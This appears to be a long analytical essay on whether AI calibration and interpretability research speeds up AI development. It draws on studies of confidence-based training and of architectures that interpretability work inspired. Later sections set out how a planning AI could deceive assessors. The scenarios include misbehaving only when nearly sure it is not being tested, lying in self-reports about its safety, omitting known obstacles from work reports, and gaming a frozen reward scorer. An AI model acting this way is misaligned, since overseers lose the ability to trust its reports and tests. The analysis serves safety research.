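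Developers can also save computation without using confidence. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures how many of a model's tokens remain unsettled until the deeper layers of the network. This measure tracked accuracy considerably better than confidence did. Using it to stop weak attempts early matched or beat the plain vote with about half the computation. Developers might therefore have found much of the saving even if confidence research had never produced DeepConf.

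Confidence can also decide which model answers a question, and calibration matters more here because the stated confidence has to match the actual accuracy. Suppose System B costs 1 per question, and a larger model costs 10 and is right 95% of the time on any question. A company that wants 95% accuracy could keep System B's answers when it states 95% and send the rest to the larger model. The average cost would be 6 per question instead of 10. With System A the company would save nothing, because it couldn't tell which answers were safe to keep. If an engineer halved System B's stated confidence, a rule to send on everything below 90% would send every question to the larger model, and the saving would disappear.

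### Training on a model's own confidence

Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key, which is expensive to produce. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the answer key with the model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty, which is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and an even spread over its whole vocabulary. In the main experiments, the model wrote seven solutions to each problem. Each solution then received a training signal

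A = (u − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where u is the solution's self-certainty. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The model never learns whether any solution was right.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with two other rewards, one for matching the correct answer and one for matching the model's own most common answer. The first two tests in the table cover mathematics and the last two cover programming, which the training did not include.

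| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training a model on its own confidence gave most of the improvement in mathematics that training with correct answers gave, and a larger improvement in programming. It also worked faster at first. After ten training steps, the model trained on confidence scored 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 75.8% for the model trained with correct answers.

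This gain, too, comes from discrimination. Halving every self-certainty score would leave A unchanged, because the formula compares each solution only with the others in its group. After training, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but the model had also become more confident overall. This training made the model more capable but was not designed to improve calibration, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward for calibration slightly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA compared with the ordinary reward.

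A model can also learn to inflate its confidence. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score the solutions. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained began adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised its score. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the scorer changed along with the model.

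Others found that the improvement does not last. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), models trained on their own confidence eventually did worse than before training, and models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, and accuracy rose and then fell in nearly all settings. Self-certainty was among the slowest to decline. Even in the most stable settings they found, training broke down after about 1,000 steps.

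He and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of training in which the reward goes to the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with probability p, then training that fully optimised for the reward would raise the probability to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 60% would rise to 80% and then to 92%. Real training moves more slowly, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right, so a model that is wrong 60% of the time in the same way becomes more and more certain of its mistake.

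When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start. Yet training on problems where the model was mostly rewarded for wrong answers led it to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

Self-confidence training therefore seems more useful as a cheap early boost than as a replacement for answer keys. The size of the boost depends on how well the model's confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones, so research that improves this discrimination could make the boost larger. He and colleagues also found that the number of steps before the breakdown predicts how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, which could spare developers expensive trial runs.

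Researchers are still trying to make the boost last. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines confidence with agreement between answers and reports that training stayed stable where training on a single reward collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) attributes part of Intuitor's decline to averaging, since a solution can have high average certainty despite weak points. In one example, average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the model's best stage to 101.60 at the end of training, and the final answer was still wrong.

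### Choosing what people label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which cases to send to human labellers. Critch and Krueger recommend this approach and mention a 2015 method by Liu and colleagues that chose questions better than random selection did, but they don't say how many labels such methods save.

As a rough illustration, suppose each example system has answered 1,000 questions and the developer can have people check only 100 of its answers. System A is equally confident in every answer, so the developer checks 100 at random and finds about 30 mistakes. With System B, the developer checks 100 answers from the uncertain half and finds about 55. Finding 55 mistakes at random would take checking about 183 answers, so System B saves 45% of the work.

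If System B's confidence figures were all halved, the labellers would still get the same cases, so this saving again comes from discrimination. Calibration helps the developer decide when to stop labelling. If "95%" is accurate, finding one mistake in the confident half takes about 20 labels on average, which may not be worth the cost.

The saving is smaller if the model can learn little from the uncertain cases. For example, a label can't help it read a photograph that is too blurred for anyone to read. System B would also make about 25 mistakes in its confident half, which people who check only uncertain cases would miss.

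The safety benefit and the speed-up both come from needing fewer labels. If a model can learn what people want from half as many labels, the developer can use the time saved to supervise the model more closely or to finish training sooner, and the method doesn't determine which.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Companies have good commercial reasons to reduce confident mistakes, whatever safety researchers do. Critch and Krueger expected people to pursue many of their research directions for reasons unrelated to human survival, and the work on confidence fits this. Three Meta employees and a Meta intern wrote *Deep Think with Confidence*, and three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI. If companies would develop these methods anyway, one more academic project may bring them forward only slightly. That would limit a single researcher's effect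 on the pace of development, but not the effect of the methods themselves.

Companies also have reasons not to use selective answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a mediocre answer that contains invented facts. Marking that gives no credit for abstaining favours guessing, as the ordinary training reward does. System B would score 70% under such marking if it answered everything and 47.5% if it abstained whenever it was unsure, so a developer who made it more careful would lower its ranking.

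Training on human ratings can also make models overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on these ratings learn to sound confident even when they are unsure.

These pressures mainly affect selective answering. They matter less for DeepConf, which raised test scores in most comparisons, and for choosing which cases to send to labellers, which users never see. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of existing tests and penalising wrong answers accordingly. If the organisations that run the tests agreed, the pressures could weaken, because models that abstained at the right times would rank higher and companies would have more reason to invest in confidence research.

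### Whether people make better decisions

Many products give advice to a person who makes the final decision, so better confidence figures only help if that person responds to them sensibly. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, which they were told came from an AI system, and could change their answer.

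The researchers scripted the advice. It was right for ten of the 20 puzzles, a better rate than the roughly 26% that people managed alone in a pilot study. In eight cases the confidence matched the advice, high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The researchers reversed this in seven cases and set the confidence to medium in the other five.

Advice with suitable confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, while advice with reversed confidence raised it by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants tended to follow wrong advice when it came with high confidence and to reject right advice when it came with low confidence.

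This supports the idea that better confidence makes AI more useful, but it is weaker evidence about calibration than the researchers' terms suggest. They call advice calibrated when it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A system that always behaved this way would have perfect discrimination. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% confident, and the study would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice for each, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

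Participants rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings differed much less between advice with suitable confidence (2.21) and advice with reversed confidence (2.09). Customers who judge a product by how useful it feels may therefore reward confidence more than calibration.

Good calibration may not be the best choice for a product that advises people. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI system looked more confident than it was, because people don't interpret probabilities perfectly. A developer who wanted the best performance from the person and the AI together might then deliberately show miscalibrated figures. Fregosi and colleagues warn that this could backfire in difficult or high-stakes decisions, where people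 may not notice that the confidence is misplaced.

### From single tasks to overall pace

These studies measure tokens, accuracy, training steps and people's answers to puzzles, but none measures the effect of calibration research on the overall pace of AI development. A large saving on one task may reduce a developer's total costs only slightly. For example, a method that removed 80% of the cost of repeated sampling would cut total costs by 8% if such sampling made up a tenth of them, and by 0.8% if it made up a hundredth. The studies do not report what share of any company's costs each task makes up.

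The calculation could also underestimate the effect. If sampling takes less computation, a developer may do much more of it, or use the extra correct solutions to train the next model. Fu and colleagues suggest using DeepConf in reinforcement learning, so that models waste less computation on poor attempts during training. If this worked, it would save computation in building models as well as in running them.

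Measuring the overall effect would require comparing how long similar developers take to build equally capable AI systems with and without these methods. This would be difficult because researchers publish the methods openly. For example, Zhao and colleagues released the code for Intuitor, so any developer chosen to represent work without these methods could already be using it.

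## How transparency tools could speed up AI development

In their warning about transparency tools, Critch and Krueger assume that engineers would use the tools to build more complex systems, on which the tools might then fail. For this to happen, knowledge about the inside of one network has to reach the people who build the next. It can reach them as an idea for a better design or as a tool they run during training, and researchers have documented an example of each.

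### From induction heads to a new architecture

In 2022 a team at Anthropic studied how transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn from examples in a prompt. They attributed most of this ability to induction heads, small parts of a network that find where the current token appeared earlier and copy what came after it.

Researchers based mainly at Stanford used this finding to diagnose what state space models (SSMs), a rival to transformers, lacked. Transformers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. An SSM instead carries forward a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 SSMs were clearly worse than transformers at language.

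Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested small SSMs on two artificial tasks inspired by the Anthropic work. In the induction task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then saw "a" again and had to answer "2". Two existing SSMs did badly. Fu, Dao and colleagues concluded that SSMs had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens across a text, and designed a layer called H3 to do both:

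output = Q × Hold(Shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each multiplied by different learned weights. Shift is an SSM that delays its input, and Hold is an SSM that can keep information for the rest of the text. On the example above, the layer can work like this:

1. Shift delays K by one step, so the record of "a" arrives together with "2".
2. Multiplying the two lets "2" into the part of the memory that belongs to "a".
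3. Hold keeps it there while the model reads the other pairs.
4. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases "2".

The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models on the artificial tasks. The last column gives the perplexity of 12-layer models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
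|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

Without attention layers, H3 was three points better than the best older SSM and almost as good as a transformer. When both SSMs had two attention layers, H3's lead shrank to 0.2 points because those layers supplied most of what H3 added.

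Fu, Dao and colleagues scaled up the version with two attention layers. At 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A smaller version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Induction heads contributed little to this speed, since SSMs already had a compact memory.

The design also drew on older ideas. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and the multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention needs. Interpretability research mainly gave the designers reason to think these small recall tasks mattered for language as a whole.

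### Whether H3 changed frontier models

H3 stayed small, but later designers reused parts of it. *Mamba* (2023) describes H3 as the basis of the best-known SSM architectures and simplifies its basic block. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a "short convolution", which mixes each token with the few before it, and describes this as a generalisation of H3's shift. One version of the paper's DeltaNet model also copies H3's placement of two attention layers, one near the start and one in the middle.

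DeltaNet's central idea came from elsewhere. It stores associations in a matrix S, which it updates at each token with the delta rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − β(Sₜ₋₁k − v)kᵀ

The vector k is a key, such as "a" in the recall task, and v is the value to store with it. Sₜ₋₁k is the value the memory currently gives for that key, so the update corrects the memory in proportion to its error. With β = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and with β = 0 nothing changes. Engineers have long used this rule in signal processing, and Schlag and colleagues had applied it to language models before H3. Yang and colleagues developed a way to train such models efficiently on modern hardware.

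In July 2026 this line of work reached a model near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, placed K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, trace its attention method back to DeltaNet. The main addition to DeltaNet, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), is that different parts of the memory can fade at different rates. K3 applies short convolutions to its queries, keys and values, and Chen and colleagues infer from an earlier Moonshot model that it has about three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every layer of full attention.

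One component of a frontier-scale model therefore goes back to a design that interpretability research inspired. It is less clear how much this component contributes. In Yang and colleagues' tests at 340 million parameters, a short convolution improved DeltaNet's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.08 to 28.24, but worsened the perplexity of another design, GLA, from 28.65 to 29.47. At 1.3 billion parameters, it made almost no difference to GLA. DeltaNet also got a perfect score without any convolution in the hardest setting of a recall test.

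Moonshot could probably have built something like K3 without H3, and other engineers might have thought of mixing neighbouring tokens anyway. The case is good evidence that developers can use interpretability findings in frontier systems, but weak evidence that the findings led to those systems much sooner.

It also doesn't settle the second half of Critch and Krueger's mechanism, because existing tools may still work on a new architecture. Researchers found induction heads by studying attention, which K3 still uses in some of its layers. Yang and colleagues point out that DeltaNet's calculations can be rewritten to produce a similar matrix of links between tokens, which might help people interpret it. But producing this matrix takes a great deal of computation for long texts, where such architectures save the most.

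Understanding has led to better designs in other cases besides H3. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits research on oddities in attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". One such oddity is "attention sinks", tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention. But the essay counts informal analysis and intuition as interpretability work. Under this broad definition, interpretability has certainly sped up AI development, though much of the credit goes to ordinary troubleshooting that engineers would do anyway.

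### Internal features as rewards

Critch and Krueger suggest using measures of transparency as training objectives, to produce systems that are easier for people to understand. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used a transparency tool as a training objective, but their goal was to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

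Checking a long answer for false statements is expensive, because the checker may have to search the web for every claim. But a model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is true, even when the model does not express any doubt. A probe, a small classifier trained on this activity, can read that information cheaply. The Goodfire researchers used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters:

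1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search, labelled the claims as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's answers and another to estimate the probability that each claim was false.
3. When this probability was high, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
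4. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had resolved the problem. The reward was this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that the same job would have cost $344,064 with Gemini, about 90 times as much.

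Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last two gains require the probes to keep running after training. Without any reinforcement learning, adding the probes and inserting the model's own corrections still reduced false claims by about 31%, more than half of the full reduction.

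The probes also depend on calibration. The Goodfire researchers checked that the probes were well calibrated and set the threshold for a suspicious claim at 0.7. Halving every probability would put all claims below the threshold, so the system would never correct anything. Choosing the best of several corrections would still work, because their order would stay the same. Progress in calibration could therefore make transparency tools more useful for training, and the two kinds of research could together speed up AI development.

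This speed-up is real but narrow. The researchers obtained a usable reward for a task on which feedback was expensive, but Gemma's scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. Its answers still contained about 63 factual claims on average, so it had not simply learned to say less. A larger effect on general ability would depend on extending the method. The researchers next want to use it to make models less sycophantic and to shorten their code and reasoning without losing performance. Shorter reasoning would make models cheaper to run.

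### Training a model to satisfy the detector

The common objection to this method is that a model may learn to satisfy the detector instead of behaving better. It could write text that scores well for the wrong reasons, or its internal activity could change until the probe no longer detects falsehoods. Either way, developers would lose a tool they might need later to check the model.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and a detector catches 56 of them. If training removes exactly those 56, the model improves, but the detector catches none of the remaining 44. Developers who relied on the detector would conclude that the model had stopped making false claims.

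The Goodfire researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. Training could not alter the copy, so changes in the trained model's internal activity could not fool the probes. The trained model could still write text that exploits the probes' mistakes. In the Intuitor experiments, the model learned to exploit the frozen scorer. The ratings for legibility and relevance give some protection against such tricks.

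The results are encouraging for the 360 training steps the researchers ran. Gemini's checks confirmed that false claims had become less common, and the reward probes worked about equally well on the trained model's own internal activity. The two probes that looked for false claims, which the researchers had not trained the model against, still caught 56% of them. But Gemini also produced the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistakes it made could have gone unnoticed despite manual checks. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

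Developers face the same choice with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading this reasoning is one of the simplest ways to see how a model reached an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that it may reveal things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If developers also rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, models might learn to leave those things out.

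OpenAI therefore aims to keep the chain of thought hidden from the automated graders that help set rewards during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

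A developer who keeps the graders away from this text gives up information that might improve training in order to preserve a way of checking the model. Transparency can also require more computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needs more computation to run. The paper calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A developer who accepts it gets a more transparent system at the same level of ability, so in this case transparency slows development.

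### The dispute over publication

If interpretability findings can help people build more capable systems, researchers have to decide whether to publish them. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long publicly supported interpretability research. In 2023 he wrote that he still did, but that researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He acknowledged that secrecy harms research. To reduce that harm, he favoured a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the most capable systems.

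Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took up the question the same year in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out in detail the calculations inside a network. Hobbhahn and Chan argued that there was no general answer, and that the decision to publish should depend mainly on how much a finding helps safety compared with how much it helps build more capable systems.

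One reply to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that interpretability doesn't deserve special caution. In any field, it said, researchers should hold back a result if they have a specific reason to think it dangerous, as some nuclear physicists once did. Another reply disagreed, arguing that making models more capable is easier than understanding them and that many more people are trying to do it, so people working on capabilities are likely to use a published insight first. The writer preferred invitation-only workshops, where organisers can choose who attends.

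H3 soon became the test case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the H3 paper had drawn on Anthropic's work on induction heads. The post predicted that H3 would probably not bring powerful AI much closer and that its type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available. It still treated H3 as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, because the case showed that better understanding can lead to more capable systems.

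Someone, evidently Chan, disagreed in a reply. Chan knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to the best models or survived the move to larger scale. Chan attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that clever structure in neural networks usually loses out to simple methods with more computation. Chan did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because so few advances last that each case is weak evidence about the next, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

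Kimi K3 weakens the factual part of this reply, because it still uses the short convolution from H3 and is about a thousand times larger than H3, which had under 3 billion parameters. The post's prediction about the architecture also looks less likely to be right, since a relative of H3 has come close to the best proprietary models. Kimi K3 does less to weaken Chan's broader point, because the short convolution is simple and its measured benefit is small and inconsistent.

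Others who replied to the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about how to weigh the harm. One argued that interpretability is harmful overall, because any insight could be used to make models either safer or more capable, and more people work on making them more capable. This person recommended that researchers focus on what models value, because those results would be harder to use for anything else. A critic answered that a narrow programme may miss problems nobody knew to look for.

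The same critic also questioned whether an insight must help capability more than safety because capability is the easier problem. One more way to improve a model may add little if engineers already have many, while a first workable safety method could be extremely valuable if researchers have none. This objection is sound, but it supports interpretability research only if that research produces such a method.

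Another commenter thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that the benefits of a thriving, open field outweighed the risk. In their view, barriers to sharing would damage the field, and persuading people who build more capable models to study how models work instead would probably be good for safety. They also told newcomers not to worry, because a first project is very unlikely to have any effect.

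Some interpretability researchers now try to improve capabilities on purpose, whereas much of this debate assumed that such gains would be an accidental result of trying to understand models. The Goodfire researchers present their method as a step towards interpretability research that deliberately gives models desirable abilities, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. The small number of lasting advances before 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how much interpretability will speed up AI development.

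## Why the reports may fail when a system can plan deception

Faster development would be much less worrying if calibration methods still worked on the systems it produced. Critch and Krueger suggest that they might not, because a system able to plan could deceive the people who assess it. They don't set out the reasoning behind this suggestion, but it probably has four steps:

1. People can measure calibration only on claims whose truth they can check.
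2. Before deployment, nobody can check the claim that a near-prepotent system is safe.
3. Trust in a safety report therefore rests on the assumption that the system is as reliable where nobody can check as it is where somebody can.
4. A system that can plan, and can tell these two situations apart, could break this assumption without spoiling its record.

The first three steps would apply to an honest system too. But tests miss an ordinary fault, such as overconfidence on hard questions, only by accident. A system that plans its deception has a reason to hide it during testing, and may adapt when the assessors introduce new tests.

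### Ten false claims in a good record

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims that people can check, each with 99% confidence, and 990 of them are true. The system is perfectly calibrated on these claims. It then makes ten claims about its own safety, also with 99% confidence, and all ten are false. The share of true claims falls from 99.0% to 98.0% (990 of 1,010), about one percentage point below the system's stated confidence. That gap is smaller than the one of about three points that Damani and colleagues' method left, even on the kind of question they had trained the model to answer.

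The assessors wouldn't see even this small drop, because they can't check the ten safety claims. Their record would still show 990 true claims out of 1,000, just as it would if all ten were true. With a longer record, the drop would be even smaller. Ten false safety claims added to 100,000 checkable claims would lower the overall rate of true claims only from 99% to 98.99%.

The Brier score would change more, roughly doubling from 0.0099 to 0.0195, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. But nobody can calculate it without knowing which claims are true.

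A single report is even harder to judge. If a system assigns a probability of 99% to the statement that it is safe and the statement turns out to be false, the system may still be well calibrated, since about one in a hundred statements assigned that probability should be false.

In Critch and Krueger's analogy, Alice could dismiss Bob because of his poor record and Charlie because he had none. A deceptive AI system would be more like a salesman who earns her trust with an excellent record and then cheats her on the largest sale.

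Rewarding calibration doesn't remove this problem. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, stating the true probability is the best policy only for claims that somebody later scores. Even if somebody scored the safety claim, the penalty for lying might be too small. A system that put its chance of being safe at 5% but reported 99% would lose (0.99 − 0.05)², or about 0.88 points. The loss can't exceed one point per claim, so a system that valued its deployment at more than one point would still gain by lying.

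Temperature scaling would not help either, because engineers will find almost nothing to correct if the system is honest and well calibrated on the questions they use to choose the temperature.

### What 300 clean tests can show

Developers who don't want to take a system's word can test how it behaves. Suppose they give it 300 opportunities to misbehave and it takes none of them. If the system misbehaved at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failures would be

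(1 − f)³⁰⁰

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. If a system passes all 300, its developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence is about 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests.

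The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the testers notice every failure. It also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that the system recognises a share d of the tests, behaves well in all of those, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it misbehaves at a rate f in use, its failure rate in tests is only f(1 − d). The 300 clean tests then show only that f is below about 1%/(1 − d):

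| Share of tests the system recognises | Highest failure rate in use that 300 clean tests leave possible |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | nearly 100% |

A patient system could pass its tests even if it recognised few of them for certain. Much as in selective answering, it could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when it was nearly sure that a situation was real. If it would lose 99 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it would do best to misbehave only when it was at least 99% sure that nobody was testing it. It would then pass almost every test, and could wait for a few unmistakably real situations after its release. Good calibration would make this strategy more effective, because the system could rely on its own estimate of whether it was being tested.

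### How well models recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute measured this evaluation awareness in 12 models (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether someone needed the answer or only wanted to see how the model would respond. A record's score was the share of questions on which the model answered that it was a test.

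The AUROC, which measures how well these scores separated tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest had the highest AUROC. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources, which may differ from the companies' own traffic. How real a record looked also depended on which model produced it, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores in one experiment.

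The method also assumes that models answer the questions honestly, an assumption Li and colleagues did not test. A model that concealed its ability to recognise tests would get a low score, making the supposed upper limit too low. Measurements of evaluation awareness that rely on asking the model have the same weakness as the safety reports they are supposed to support.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check whether it distinguishes tests from real use without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In all six, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method on 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion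 parameters, and found that evaluation awareness increased with size according to a power law. If this trend continued in much larger systems, 300 clean tests would prove less and less as systems approached prepotence. But the trend comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

Awareness of being tested can also increase while a model is being trained. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited by Li and colleagues, the rate at which the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Its actual awareness may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

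A related habit can develop even when developers are training only for ability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call it metagaming, which means reasoning about how people reward, grade or supervise a task. OpenAI reported that metagaming increased over parts of the capability training of o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in tests of alignment, tests of ability and games.

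A model's ability to recognise a test matters for the 300-test calculation only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing models' internal signals of awareness changed their safety-related behaviour. Outside the laboratory, the effect can go in an unexpected direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

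In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seems to have depended on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% when a model correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it mistook the test for one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material.

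Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample. Their result is still evidence that today's models do not routinely fake good behaviour during tests. It also undermines the assumption behind the 300-test calculation, because the test results did not match behaviour in use. The tests made these models look less safe than they were. They could make models that are better at guessing what a test measures look safer than they are, since correct guesses went with better behaviour.

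### Knowing and saying

To give an honest confidence report, a system has to estimate a probability well and then state the probability it estimated. When people can check the claims, a low calibration error shows that the stated figures are good, whatever happened inside the system. When they can't, a system with excellent internal estimates might state different ones, and assessors would have no score to reveal the difference. The 2025 benchmark MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy for this kind of reason.

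Prasad and Nguyen's debates between language models provide some evidence that a model's stated confidence can differ from its private reasoning. Each model stated its chance of winning and explained that figure in private notes. When the notes also contained a number, it did not match the stated figure in 9.4% of cases when different models debated and 17.6% when a model debated a copy of itself. When copies could see each other's stated confidence, the rate rose to 20.4%, and most of the mismatches were overstatements.

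This could be bluffing, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 40% to 50% of the notes contained a number. The models' average opening confidence was also almost the same whether their opponents could see it (63.5%) or not (64.1%), so being seen did not raise it overall. Some of the mismatches may come from careless reasoning.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are a clearer case. According to OpenAI's report on its tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model knows about an obstacle and doesn't mention it, the problem is in what it says, and training it to estimate probabilities better would not fix that.

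A system could also learn to give dishonest reports without planning to. Critch and Krueger warn that training a system's explanations merely to convince people in effect trains the system to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. The same could happen with confidence reports. Human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings of safety reports might teach a system to reassure them.

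### Who makes the report

A developer could get a safety report from the system itself, from a separate predictor or from human assessors. Critch and Krueger imagine asking "a confidence reporting system" about another AI system, but they don't say whether the two should be separate.

The concern about deception is strongest when a system reports on itself, because the system that might want to deceive the assessors also chooses the number it gives them. It may also know things about itself that nobody else can observe, so the assessors can't easily replace its report with a better one.

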